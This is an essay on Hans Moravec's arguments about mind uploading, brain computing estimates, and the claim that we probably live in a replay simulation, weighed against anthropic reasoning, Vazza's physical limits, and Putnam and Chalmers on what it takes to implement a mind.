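# Hans Moravec on simulated worlds and whether we live in one

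## Moravec's texts and the idea of a mind inside a simulated world

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a simulation, meaning a computation whose states represent the states of a world, possibly including the minds in it. Most people now meet the idea through the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published his simulation argument in 2003. Eleven years earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote, for a talk to librarians, that the present moment is almost certainly a replay of human life in the thoughts of a far more powerful mind. He started from what philosophers call substrate-independence, the view that a mind depends on the pattern of processing and not on the material that carries it out. Many people who reject his conclusion would accept this premise. If it is right, a computer could have a mind, and a simulated world could have inhabitants.

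### The texts

Moravec, born in 1948, took his doctorate at Stanford in 1980 with a thesis on a robot that steered using images from its camera. He then went to Carnegie Mellon University, where he helped set up the Robotics Institute. He told Charles Platt, in the *Wired* interview *Superhumanism* (1995), that he had spent most of the 1970s trying to teach a robot to cross a room. By 1979 the robot succeeded three times out of four, taking five hours to travel 90 feet. This work gave him a fair idea of how much computing vision requires, and his estimate of the brain's computing power starts from there.

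Moravec was thinking about moving a mind out of its brain before he wrote any of his books. According to Platt, another student in high school said that no machine could ever be truly human. Moravec asked him to suppose that someone replaced a person's neurons one at a time with manufactured parts that did the same job, and asked when the person's humanity would be lost. *MindChildren*, a reader's 2003 review on zhurnaly.com, mentions an early article on the same theme that Moravec sent the reviewer from Stanford in the later 1970s.

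Moravec developed the idea in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), a paper for a symposium at Yale, and then in *Mind Children*, which Harvard University Press published in October 1988. His talk to librarians, *Pigs in Cyberspace*, is dated May 1992, and the magazine *Extropy* printed it early in 1993. Platt's interview followed in 1995. The online magazine *Telepolis* published *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* in June 1996. A later version dates from 1998, as does Moravec's next book, *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, whose seventh chapter covers the same subject. His own list of publications dates *Robot* to November 1998 and an informal report called "Existence as Ascription" to December, though both are often dated 1999.

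### Emptying a skull

The best-known version of Moravec's brain-replacement story is in *Mind Children*. He retold it in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book. A patient lies in an operating room beside a computer that has the power of a human brain but no program to run. An anesthetic numbs the skull but leaves the patient fully conscious. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand equipped with microscopic instruments on the brain's surface. The instruments scan the first few millimeters of tissue, map its chemistry and detect the pulses passing among the neurons. Using these measurements and a thorough understanding of human neural architecture, the surgeon writes a program that models this layer of tissue. The program runs in a small part of the computer and receives copies of the tissue's inputs. The surgeon and patient compare the program's output with the tissue's,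 and the surgeon adjusts the program until the two nearly match.

Then the patient gets a button. For as long as the patient holds it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the layer's own signals and put the program's output in their place. The patient presses, lets go, presses again, and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the idle tissue and goes down to the next layer. In the end the skull is empty and the patient has never lost the train of thought. The surgeon lifts out the hand, the abandoned body dies, and after a moment of quiet and dark the patient's eyes open in a new body. (In the 1986 telling the surgeon works through clumps of about 100 neurons, with tiny relays where the later version has electrodes.)

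If every program turns the tissue's inputs into the tissue's outputs, the rest of the brain carries on as before, and so does everything the patient says and does. That condition is demanding, because whatever a layer of brain contributes to thinking must pass through signals that instruments can read and a program can reproduce. To conclude that the mind continues as well as the behavior, the reader must also assume that nothing mental depends on the brain being made of tissue. This is again the premise of substrate-independence, which the surgery illustrates vividly but cannot prove.

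The button is also a weaker test than it looks. Even if replacing a layer dimmed the patient's experience a little, the remaining tissue would receive the same signals as before, so the patient would still press the button, let go and report that nothing had changed. Because the test gives the same result whether or not experience survives, it is no evidence that experience survives. However, anyone who thinks that consciousness fades during the operation must also think that it fades without the patient noticing, or at least without the patient being able to mention it, and many people find that harder to believe than that a machine can think. Moravec said in the *Wired* interview that if a robot acts conscious and claims to be conscious, we have no way of proving that it isn't. That is true, but it only shifts the burden of proof. He tried to do better with his later account of consciousness,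 on which a mind exists by interpreting itself.

### Is the copy the patient?

More commonly, critics accept that the program would think and feel but deny that it would be the patient. They say that however smoothly the surgeon works, the patient dies and is replaced by a deluded impostor with the same name and memories. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec calls this the "body identity" position because it ties a person to particular matter. He argues instead for "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and he calls the rest "mere jelly".

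He argues for the change of view with a matter transmitter from science fiction. It scans a traveler, takes the body apart atom by atom, and sends the description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate from local atoms. The transmitter kills the traveler on the body view, but on the pattern view the traveler survives and steps out at the other end. If there are two receivers, Moravec holds that both people who step out are the traveler, although it may seem that at most one can be. He compares this to a sentence printed in a thousand books, which is still one sentence and is lost only when the last copy and the last memory of it are gone.

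Moravec notes that a person, unlike a sentence, is a process, so two running copies will drift apart. In his view, destroying one copy at the instant of arrival kills nobody, because the other can still think and do everything that person might have, but killing one after both have lived for a year is the murder of a unique human being.

This reply establishes less than it seems to. If two copies are different people after a year, the traveler cannot be strictly identical with both. Moravec ends up defending a kind of survival that comes in degrees, in which more of you is lost in the accident the older your backup tape is. Perhaps that is all anyone ought to want from survival, but a patient about to have the operation may reasonably want more. This dispute hardly matters to the question of whether we live in a simulation, because the objector, as Moravec states the case, concedes that the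 operation produces a new person. The people in a simulated world need not have had an earlier biological life.

### How much computing a brain takes

Moravec also wanted to know how large the computer beside the operating table would have to be. He took the retina as his yardstick, since it is the best understood major part of the human nervous system and since researchers in computer vision had spent twenty years writing programs that do similar work. About 100 million photocells feed layers of cells that average and compare their signals and detect spots, lines and motion. A million ganglion cells then send the results down the optic nerve, each at about ten results per second. A vision program, in Moravec's reckoning, needs at least 100 instructions to compute one such result. So:

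10^6 cells × 10 results per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second.

That was about the power of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer. He multiplied by 10,000 to get from the retina to the whole brain, which gives 10^13, or ten trillion, instructions per second. Computing power per dollar had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, he thought, a supercomputer would reach that speed in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

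Moravec describes the factor of 10,000 as a compromise. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because the retina's neurons are unusually small. Scaling by neuron count alone would give 10^12 instructions per second and by volume alone 10^14, so the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction even if the retina is typical of the brain. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, from around 2000, Moravec moved to the top of that range, with a figure of almost 100 trillion instructions per second (about 10^14), and still called the extrapolation risky.

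The retina figure also may not apply to the surgery. It estimates the computing power needed to get the retina's results by whatever method suits a computer. The robot surgeon instead copies the tissue's own signaling, closely enough that the neighboring neurons respond as before, and a model of that kind might need much more computing power. If so, 10^13 is a fair guess at what it takes to build a machine as capable as a person but a poor guess at what it takes to transfer a particular person. This imprecision matters little to Moravec's later arguments that rely on the figure, since the computers of his far future exceed any of these estimates many times over. Bostrom also used the retina estimate.

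### From a simulated brain to a closed world

At the end of the operation there is a simulated brain in a robot body, in the ordinary world. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* Moravec gives a reason for simulating more than the brain. Human minds do badly without senses. After twelve hours in a dark, silent tank of salt water at body temperature, a person begins to hallucinate, as the mind turns up the volume in search of a signal that is not there. A human mind in a computer would therefore need a body and surroundings, and if no robot is there to supply them, the computer must. (A chess program needs neither. Its whole world is chess, and Moravec calls it a mind without a body.)

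The 1998 version of *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* gives the fullest account of how one gets from there to a sealed world. It starts with virtual reality, in which someone wearing goggles and a body suit sees a made-up world but can still bruise a shin on real furniture. If the simulation is connected directly to the nerves, the physical body is no longer needed, leaving a brain in a vat that is kept alive by machinery and supplied with a simulated body. Chemical or electrical disturbances in the vat can still affect the experience. Replacing the failing parts of the brain with working simulations, as the surgeon did, removes this last physical tie. The person and the world are then both inside one program, which could run unnoticed, with no outward sign of the person inside or what they felt.

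Everything that happens in the simulated world follows from the program, so the program's rules serve as its laws of physics. A patient inhabitant could work out at least some version of those rules by experiment, as physicists do. But Moravec holds that the inhabitant could not deduce "the nature or even existence of the simulating computer", because the relationships inside the simulation would be the same on any machine that ran the program correctly. The machine could run fast or slowly, or stop for a century and start again. It could store its data as charges on chips or marks on a tape, and its numbers could be in binary or in Roman numerals. An experiment performed inside the simulation returns only what the program computes, which is the same on all of these machines, so the inhabitant could not tell them apart by experiment.

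A computer's workings can differ greatly from the world it simulates. In the last chapter of *Mind Children*, Moravec describes Bill Gosper's fast method for running the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and then applies the idea to our own universe. Gosper's program stores the outcome of each pattern it has worked out and looks it up when the pattern recurs, which lets it skip enormous numbers of steps. The resulting grid is identical to the one the slow method produces, so no record kept inside it could show which method the computer had used.

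All this assumes that the simulation runs correctly. A hardware fault or an operator's intervention would appear inside as a breach of the world's laws, and a suspicious inhabitant might conclude that the world was simulated, or might look for a better law. In 1986 Moravec had considered a less faithful kind of simulation, in which a superintelligent being reads a full description of a person and works out how that person's life would go. The being could skip the dull parts, choose an ending and work backward to what must have led to it, or leave two alternatives blurred together because it didn't care which one happened. Moravec wrote that the person might notice such shortcuts. He then observed that quantum mechanics describes a world in which unobserved events happen in every possible way at once, called the waters murky, and went no further. He was right to stop there, because quantum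 mechanics would look the same if it were simply how an unsimulated world works.

### Bringing back the dead

The people in these stories enter the computer alive, but in *Mind Children* Moravec also proposed recovering people who had died long before anyone could scan them. The blog of the journal *The New Atlantis*, which criticized the passage in detail, quotes him on the method. Archaeologists already learn about historical figures from potsherds, scraps of documents and X-rays of mummies. Superintelligent archaeologists, with instruments that could measure buried objects atom by atom, could eventually reconstruct the long dead "in near-perfect detail at any stage of their life". They could also use the person's genetic code, film, handwriting, medical records and the memories of friends, where these survive.

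The blog's reply is that the record is too thin and of the wrong kind. It is thin even for Isaac Newton, and almost nothing survives about his mother. Nearly all of it concerns a person's outward life, and letters show what the writer wanted other people to read. Many different inner lives would have left the same traces, so no instrument can determine from those traces which one the person had.

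By 1995 Moravec had a more ambitious method, which would avoid the problem of the thin record if it worked. In the *Wired* interview, as preserved in Elon University's database of predictions, he describes machines of the far future rebuilding human society by tracing atomic events backward in time. But this would require knowing where all the atoms and all the light are now. The light that bounced off Newton is about three hundred light-years away, and no instrument will ever catch up with it, so the proposal looks hopeless as a way of getting Newton himself back.

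Accuracy matters a great deal for bringing Newton back to life, but much less for whether the simulation contains a conscious person. On Moravec's premises, a simulated Newton with an invented mother and the wrong thoughts about comets would be as conscious as the real one, and would take his made-up past for his own. Moravec does not apply this idea to his readers in *After Life*, but he does in *Pigs in Cyberspace*.

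## From future computing power to the claim that we are probably simulated

In *Pigs in Cyberspace* Moravec puts his readers in the position of the simulated Newton, living a past that may be made up. Most of the essay forecasts how machines will settle the universe. The claim about us comes in the last paragraph, where he leaves several of its steps for the reader to fill in. In order, they are:

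1. Machines will settle space, because biological humans are badly suited to it. As the open frontier runs out, success will depend on getting more out of the matter already in hand, until all of it is computing machinery. Moravec calls the result a cyberspace.
2. Minds in cyberspace must pay for memory and computing time. Human minds need a simulated body to stay sane, so they cannot compete with minds that have none. Most will strip away their human parts until nothing human remains.
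3. The bodiless minds that take over will now and then think about the human past.
4. If such a mind is powerful enough and tries hard enough, it will recall a past event in such detail that the people in it are alive again.
5. Cyberspace will be so large and last so long that its minds will replay all of human history many times, in many variations, even if they spend only an infinitesimal part of their energy on it.
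6. The present moment is therefore almost certainly part of a replay.

The claim that a detailed enough memory contains living people depends on substrate-independence. The argument does not need the decline of human minds, since humanlike descendants could replay history too and would have more obvious reasons to. Moravec compares a human in cyberspace to someone in a diving suit plodding along among acrobatic dolphins, and he expects minds that cannot pay their way to shrink and disappear. That decline complicates the argument, because a mind that spends memory on ancient humans also needs some way to pay for it. Moravec's cyberspace allows for this, since it has artists whose work other minds buy for idiosyncratic reasons.

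### How many people would fit

Moravec supports the claim about size with a calculation of storage. He mentions a result of the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, which suggests that the mass and volume of one hydrogen atom could hold about a megabyte. He then sets it aside in favor of a much more cautious figure, 100 atoms for each bit:

- 10^56 atoms in the solar system ÷ 100 atoms per bit = 10^54 bits
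- 10^15 bits for a brain × 1,000 for its body and surroundings = 10^18 bits per person
- 10^18 bits × 1 million people = 10^24 bits per city
- 10^54 bits ÷ 10^24 bits per city = 10^30 cities per solar system
- 10^30 cities × 10^11 stars = 10^41 cities per galaxy

He gives 10^51 cities for the visible universe, with its 10^11 galaxies. His own factors yield 10^52, so he lost a factor of ten, but this makes no difference to the argument. Nearly all of the solar system's atoms are in the sun, and leaving it unused would lower the total by two or three powers of ten, which doesn't matter much either.

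Moravec's figures illustrate the scale. About 10^11 people have ever lived, and storing them at 10^18 bits each would take 10^29 bits. A trillionth of one solar system's storage is 10^42 bits, enough for 10^13 copies of everyone who has ever lived.

These figures cover storage, not processing. Storing a person captures one instant, but replaying a life means computing all the instants that follow. Moravec later allowed 10^14 instructions per second for a brain. At that rate, a life of 10^9 seconds (about 32 years, a plausible average when so many people died young) takes 10^23 instructions, and all 10^11 lives take 10^34, not counting their surroundings. The essay gives no processing speed for cyberspace, so we cannot calculate from it how long a replay would take. Bostrom's 2003 paper did estimate how fast future computers could run.

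### From many replays to "almost certainly"

Many replays do not yet make it likely that we are in one. Moravec supplied the missing step in his 1995 interview with Platt. The robots will re-create us any number of times, he said, whereas "the original version of our world exists, at most, only once", so we are much more likely to be in a re-creation. If there are N replays, each with as many people as the original history, the simulated share of all these people is

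N / (N + 1).

Nine replays make it 90 percent, and 10^13 replays leave only about one person in ten trillion unsimulated. (Moravec said "at most" because he doubted that there had to be an original at all.)

To get from this share to a probability about ourselves, we need the indifference principle, the principle that if you cannot tell which of several observers you are, you should give each possibility equal credence. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, illustrates this with a smoker who knows that one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer. Without other relevant information, the smoker should put the risk at one in fifteen. Most smokers know much more about themselves, but little of it bears on cancer. Thomas argues that, similarly, your name and address are not evidence of whether you are simulated.

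Even if the replays are made in the future, we could be in one, because people in a replay of 1995 would also see 1995 on their calendars. Bostrom (2025) argues in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that if everyone with experiences like ours guesses that they live before the simulations, almost everyone guesses wrong. This is a good argument, provided that the simulations do eventually get made.

Moravec was not sure of his projection of the future. According to Platt, he called it "at least 50 percent probable", yet he also called the chance that things are as they seem "essentially negligible". These figures appear to conflict, because if there is up to an even chance that the machines never arrive, there seems to be up to an even chance that nobody ever replays us and that this is the original history. Whether they do conflict depends on how we should compare possible futures that contain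 different numbers of people.

Suppose there are two possible futures, each with a prior probability of one half. One contains N replays and the other contains none. Philosophers have proposed two rules for such cases.

Under the self-sampling assumption, as stated in Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, the group among whom they count themselves. The assumption applies only within each possible future, so the replay future is not more probable because it contains more people. Its probability of one half is split among N + 1 populations, N of them simulated, so the probability that we are simulated is ½ × N/(N + 1), which is just under one half when N is large.

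Under the self-indication assumption, observers should reason as if they were picked at random from all possible observers, so a future with more people gets more weight. The entry *self indication assumption* on the discussion site LessWrong explains this with a coin toss that creates one observer on heads and two on tails. Each of the three possible observers gets a probability of one third, so anyone who wakes up should think tails twice as likely as heads. In Moravec's case, N of the N + 2 possible populations are simulated, so the probability of being simulated is N/(N + 2).

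| Number of replays | People weighed only within each future | Futures with more people count for more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 49.95% | 99.8% |
| 10^13 | just under 50% | all but 2 parts in 10^13 |

In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping reaches the middle column by a different route. He gives even odds to the hypotheses that somebody does or does not run such simulations, and averages over the two. The probability that we are unsimulated is then one half plus 1/(2(N + 1)), so he concludes that we are slightly more likely to be in the original world than not. He also counts simulations run inside other simulations, but these only make N larger. The probability that we are simulated stays below one half only because he starts with even odds. Someone who was 90 percent sure of Moravec's forecast would end up almost 90 percent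 sure of being simulated. By this reasoning, nobody can be more confident of living in a replay than that replays will happen, and it is far too strong to call the chance that we are unsimulated "negligible".

The self-indication assumption justifies Moravec's word "negligible", but it would also justify relying on much worse forecasts. If a forecast of 10^13 replays had only one chance in a million of being right, the odds that we are simulated would still be ten million to one. Anyone could use the assumption to become nearly certain of a future just by describing one with enough people in it, whatever the evidence about robots.

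The self-sampling assumption also has an awkward result, because it depends on who belongs in the reference class. The table assumes that the class contains only people with lives like ours, but Moravec's cyberspace also contains vast numbers of superminds. Suppose we count them too, and only one observer in a trillion there is a replayed human. We would then be far less likely to find ourselves human if that future is coming than if it isn't, so we should conclude that it almost certainly isn't. Bostrom suggests that one lesson of such puzzles may be to leave some observers out of the class.

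Thomas argues for near certainty that we are simulated without directly comparing crowded futures with empty ones. Given the indifference principle, he proves that your odds of being simulated are at least as high as the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, calculated on the assumption that you are not simulated. If this is the original history, and there is an even chance that N replays or none will follow, the expected ratio is ½ × N + ½ × 0 = N/2. The odds that we are simulated are then N/2 to 1, which is again a probability of N/(N + 2).

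The dispute now depends on what Moravec's 50 percent means. If it is the probability of replays given that we are living in the original history, his two figures are consistent. If it is the probability of replays before we ask where we are, he should have said that we are about as likely to be simulated as not. The first reading fits the interview better, since he was extrapolating from the speed of computers and the unemployment rate in Europe, and taking both at face value. The second has the strange consequence that if we learned we were not simulated, we would have to conclude that our descendants will almost certainly never run the replays, however willing and able they seemed. But a critic can accept that consequence, and then Thomas's theorem yields only even odds that we are simulated.

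### Whether later minds would want to replay us

All of these calculations assume that N is large in the future Moravec predicts, but minds that could replay us might not want to. Moravec replies that our affairs will matter to superminds about as much as those of bacteria matter to us, but that people do occasionally think about bacteria, even about one particular bacterium under a microscope. In the interview with Platt, he added that the machines will be interested in us as their past, just as we are interested in how life on Earth began.

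This makes it likely that someone will think about us, but not that anyone will re-create us. Researchers who study the origin of life want to understand its chemistry and don't need to re-create the life of a particular cell. A later mind might get everything it wants from a summary, without simulating anyone. Or it might refuse on moral grounds, since a faithful re-creation would put people through the Black Death again. In the 2026 blog post *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that we are entitled to any prior view about the aims of whoever runs a simulation, or even to assume that somebody runs it.

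Moravec's best reply is that replays would need only a tiny share of the minds' storage. By his figures, one solar system could store 10^25 copies of everyone who has ever lived. If its minds gave the human past one part in 10^20 of their storage, they would have room for 100,000 copies, so a few eccentrics would be enough. However, this works only if the minds choose more or less independently. A law that binds all of them, or a moral view that every sufficiently advanced mind comes to share, would stop the eccentrics too, however much computing power they had. Moravec writes that the minds' "sheer power should ensure" the replays, but he gives no reason to rule out a constraint that would stop every mind from running them.

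### Evidence gathered inside a simulation

Moravec's forecast relies on facts about the world we see, such as how fast computers improve and how many atoms the solar system contains. If we are in a replay, these are facts about the replay, and the machine running it may be in a very different universe. So if his conclusion is right, he seems to lose his reasons for it. The objection is especially awkward for Moravec because he also holds that people inside a simulation cannot find out what is running it.

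Philosophers have mostly raised this objection against Bostrom. Jonathan Birch (2013), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, objects that Bostrom's argument assumes we have good evidence about the physical limits of computation while denying that we have good evidence about ourselves. Bostrom answers this type of objection by considering both possibilities. If we are in a simulation, then the world outside permits simulations and contains at least one. If we are not, then our evidence about computing is sound and his argument still holds. He concludes that either way, at least one of his three propositions is true, the third being that we are simulated.

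This is enough for Bostrom, because he asserts only that one of the three is true. He gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and prefers not to name a figure. Moravec says that we are almost certainly simulated, and the same reply does not support that claim. The first conditional assumes that we are simulated, so it gives no reason to believe that we are. The second assumes that we are not, in which case Moravec is wrong about us however many replays our descendants run. Neither conditional shows how probable its assumption is.

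He would do better to borrow from Thomas, who designed his argument with this objection in mind. Thomas uses our evidence about computing only under the assumption that we live in the original history, where that evidence is reliable. The rest of his argument relies on the indifference principle, so he never has to trust what a simulated person believes about the world outside.

Schwarz would therefore reject the indifference principle. He points out that everything we have observed is compatible with the world turning into plum jam tomorrow, yet we rightly give that possibility almost no credence. He thinks we should give the same low credence to a hidden outer layer of reality, even if our world contains many simulated people with experiences like ours. He admits that this begs the question against anyone who believes we are simulated. This is a reasonable way to treat skeptical hypotheses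 in general, but nothing we know suggests that the world will turn into jam, whereas Moravec's forecast, if we accept it, implies that most people in our position are simulated. Schwarz has to say that we could know this and still be right to believe that we are not simulated.

### What a replay would cost

Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated what it would take to simulate our world under the known laws of physics. Vazza, an astrophysicist, used a principle from the study of black holes that limits how much information a region of space can contain, and a thermodynamic minimum for the energy it takes to write each bit. He considered three cases:

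- **The whole visible universe, down to the smallest length in physics (about 10^-33 centimeters).** This takes 3.5 × 10^124 bits, and about 10^30 times as much energy as the universe contains.
- **The Earth alone, in the same detail.** This takes about 10^75 bits, and roughly the energy released by converting a whole globular cluster of stars.
- **A coarser Earth, still fine enough to reproduce the high-energy neutrinos that pass through it.** This takes 1.65 × 10^51 bits, and the energy for writing them is only what the sun gives off in two minutes. But even a black hole used as a computer would need between about one million and a hundred million years to work out each second of events.

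By these numbers, Moravec's 10^54 bits per solar system could not hold even a tiny part of one fully detailed Earth, and the 10^76 bits he gives for the entire visible universe could hold about ten Earths. Vazza allows that a universe with very different physical constants could simulate ours. Moravec cannot easily use this exception, because he bases his prediction of replays on the physics we know.

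Bostrom replies that Vazza has missed the point, since a simulation only has to seem real to the people inside it. It can leave out most of what is very small or very far away and fill in details when somebody looks, as video games do. If an inhabitant notices a mistake, the simulators can edit that person's memory or go back to an earlier save. The same computing power could run far more of these partial simulations than complete ones, so we should expect to be in a partial one even if complete ones are possible. Edge and Brown (2026), in a commentary on Vazza's article in the same journal, also defend Bostrom. A post announcing their response, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, praises Vazza's calculation but denies that it addresses Bostrom's basic premise.

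Vazza's third case allows less detail, but it applies the same resolution to the whole planet, down to the core, to get the neutrinos right. A simulator who only had to satisfy physicists could make up their detector readings. Vazza also tries a much longer time step, set by the shortest interval anyone has measured in a laboratory, and finds that the simulation would still run up to about ten thousand times slower than real time and need enormous power. The slowness by itself is no problem for Moravec, because his simulated people cannot tell how fast their computer runs, and a mind that expects to last billions of years might be willing to spend a million years simulating one human century.

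Moravec told Platt that the machines would model our civilization "down to the atomic level", and then added, with amusement, that they could use data compression to remove redundant and unimportant detail. His storage estimate already assumes a great deal of compression. At 10^18 bits per person, ten billion people and their surroundings take 10^28 bits, while the Earth has about 10^50 atoms. If each atom took just one bit, a solar system could store ten thousand Earths, compared with 10^26 compressed ones. Ten thousand replays would still make N/(N + 1) very close to 1. Moravec's argument therefore has enough storage for simulations at the atomic level, but not for the far finer detail of Vazza's first two cases.

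Compression might leave out people's minds as well as atomic detail. Bostrom describes simulations that run a few important individuals in full and fill the background with stand-ins who feel nothing and need little computation. Only people with experiences should be counted, so N/(N + 1) overstates the simulated share if most of a replay's population are stand-ins. But even if only one person in a million were conscious in each of 10^13 replays, the replays would still contain ten million times as many conscious people as the original history.

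## Consciousness and existence as interpretation

To count the conscious people in a replay, we need a way to tell which physical processes contain a conscious person. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, Moravec concludes that every process contains every possible mind under a suitable interpretation. He argues in small steps, most of which look harmless, and ends by claiming that all possible worlds are equally real.

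### From a change of computer to a ticking clock

The people in a simulation cannot tell which machine is running it, so an operator could move it to a completely different computer halfway through without their noticing. The new machine steps through different numbers, perhaps in a scrambled order, but an observer still sees the same pictures if the viewing program is altered to match. In principle, the operator can change the representation as radically as he likes.

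For Moravec, a process simulates a particular world if we can decode it as that world. An interpretation is a mapping from the states of a physical process to the states of a simulated world. A weather program, for example, simulates clouds because a second program can turn its numbers into pictures of clouds. Some decodings would take far too much time or computing power to carry out, but a faster computer or new mathematics might make them practical, so Moravec sees no obvious point at which a decoding becomes too difficult to count. He proposes to accept every decoding that is mathematically possible, including a lookup table that matches each state of the process with any state of the world we choose.

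Take a clock whose single hand jumps between four positions, and a simulated event with four steps, in which a woman called Ruth drops a cup. Here are two tables for the same clock:

| Clock hand | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Ruth holds a cup | Ruth hears the cup break |
| 3 | She lets go of it | She watches it fall |
| 6 | She watches it fall | She lets go of it |
| 9 | She hears it break | Ruth holds a cup |

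The clock simulates an accident with the first table and the same accident backward with the second. The four steps can go in 24 orders, each with its own table, and other tables would make the clock simulate a sunrise or a game of chess. With a long enough table, a clock that never repeated a state could simulate the whole history of a world. Moravec writes that the jostling atoms of a rock could replace the clock, and that the right table would show a complex, self-aware mind in them. He then removes the clock from the argument, since anyone who has the table can read down it at any speed.

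The obvious objection is that the table supplies almost all the information. Moravec estimates that storing one person with a body and surroundings takes 10^18 bits. The table must supply that much for every tick, while a clock with a billion distinct states supplies about 30 bits, enough to identify which line to read. Moravec more or less agrees. He compares the set of all interpretations to a library that holds every possible book in alphabetical order. Such a library adds no information, because a reader must find a book by choosing its first letter, then its second, and so on to the end, which takes as much effort as writing it.

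One might conclude that the clock simulates nothing. Moravec concludes that a simulated world can do without a clock.

His argument against a cutoff is also weaker than it looks, because a distinction can be vague and still have clear cases on both sides. Moravec mentions the wartime decoding of German radio messages, but the codebreakers knew when they had the right key because one short setting turned long stretches of gibberish into German. The table for a rock is as long as the story it yields, so using the table to produce a story is no evidence that the story was in the rock.

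### The observer inside

Even if a simulated world needs no particular kind of machine, it might seem to need someone to interpret it. In *Existence as Ascription* (1999), Moravec argues that the inhabitant can do this. He assumes substrate-independence and that a virtual world can be as vivid as the physical one, so one computer could contain both a conscious artificial mind and its whole world.

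An experimenter sets up such a computer and builds a translating box for talking with the mind inside. An accident on the way home kills the experimenter and destroys the box. The computer keeps running, and nobody suspects that it contains a mind. Later, somebody finds enough of the notes to build a new box, and the mind tells a long story about its life in the meantime.

It is hard to believe that this mind stopped existing while the box was missing. Moravec's explanation is that the mind was observing itself all along. But he says that once we allow an interpretation that only the inhabitant holds, we also allow every interpretation that contains a self-aware observer. He accepts this consequence.

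Moravec bases this view on an account of consciousness in his 1998 essay. He suggests that our ancestors evolved mechanisms for following the moods of other members of the tribe and telling stories about them, and that at some point they began to include themselves in the stories. In his account, consciousness is mainly this running and often inaccurate story about what we did and why. Viewed from outside, the story is a pattern of electrochemical events that means nothing without a psychological interpretation, but for the person whose story it is, that interpretation is part of the story.

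The lost box gives a good reason to think that a mind can exist without an outside observer, but it supports only that part of the argument. The mind could tell its story because the computer had worked out its life and stored its memories in the interval, and any correctly built box would have recovered the same story. By contrast, if we lose the first table for the four-state clock, we cannot reconstruct it from the clock, and a new table could just as well have Ruth catch the cup. Ruth cannot settle the matter by interpreting herself, because the clock contains no Ruth until we pick a table. Moravec would answer that she exists under every table that includes her, but that assumes what he set out to show.

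The account also makes it too easy to reply to people who fear that robots would be mindless however well they behaved. Any mechanism, including the human brain, has a mind on some interpretations and is mindless on others, and Moravec recommends using whichever interpretation serves our purpose. On this account, the patient in his operating room still has a mind after the surgeon has replaced the brain, but he would also have one if the surgeon had filled his skull with sand.

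### What it takes to run a program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had reached a similar result in 1988 and drawn a very different moral. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them. Take one that alternates between states A and B, and watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Call its conditions in the seven successive minutes s1 to s7, and define two new states:

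- a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7
- b = s2 or s4 or s6

The rock now goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton does, and the same trick works for any other automaton that takes no input. Putnam concluded that running the right program cannot be what makes something a mind. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Shagrir notes in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that if they are right, a human and a rock have the same functional organization.

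Someone who accepts that rocks run every program, but is sure that rocks do not think, will stop believing that a program can be enough for a mind. That person will then reject both Moravec's rock-minds and his claim that the people in the replays are conscious.

Chalmers wants to defend the view that computers can have minds, so he disputes Putnam's proof. He argues that Putnam's mapping matches only a trace, the states that an automaton passes through on one run, while a program also determines what would have happened under other conditions. Suppose Ruth's program makes her keep holding the cup if somebody calls her name. Calling her name to the clock won't stop its hand from moving to 3, which the table matches to her letting go.

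But Chalmers then shows that the unused cases are easy to supply if the automaton takes no input. The physical system needs only a reliable clock and a dial, meaning any part that stays at whatever setting it has. Each dial setting starts a new sequence of states, and we can assign the spare sequences to the cases that did not come up on the actual run. This matters for Moravec because his sealed worlds take no input either.

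Chalmers therefore describes a mind as a system of many parts and adds the requirement that each part correspond to a separate region of the physical object, so that a change in one region would affect the others as the program prescribes. Brains and working computers can meet this condition even without outside input, but a clock cannot, and no rock comes close. An object that merely imitates such a system could meet it only if every part kept a record of all the parts at every step. With three parts, the records would become 5 × 10^47 times longer within 100 steps. Chalmers admits that his definition still includes such an object and that he has no finished rule to exclude it.

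Moravec answers the demand that a system also have responses it never uses by pointing out that even a book can respond to its reader. Programmed textbooks sent students who answered A to page 56 and students who answered B to page 79. Mathematically, he says, a robot or a person is only a compact encoding of a script like this, with a response to every possible history of inputs.

He is right about the textbook, and Chalmers concedes, uneasily, that a complete lookup table might count as running a simple automaton. This does not help the case for the clock, which has no alternative pages. They would all have to go into the table, and then the table would produce the responses. The word "compact" also understates the difference between a script and a program. With two possible inputs at each of 100 steps, the script needs 2^100 endings, about 10^30, while a program that works out the right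 ending on demand might fit on a page. The program can be that short because its parts interact, as Chalmers requires.

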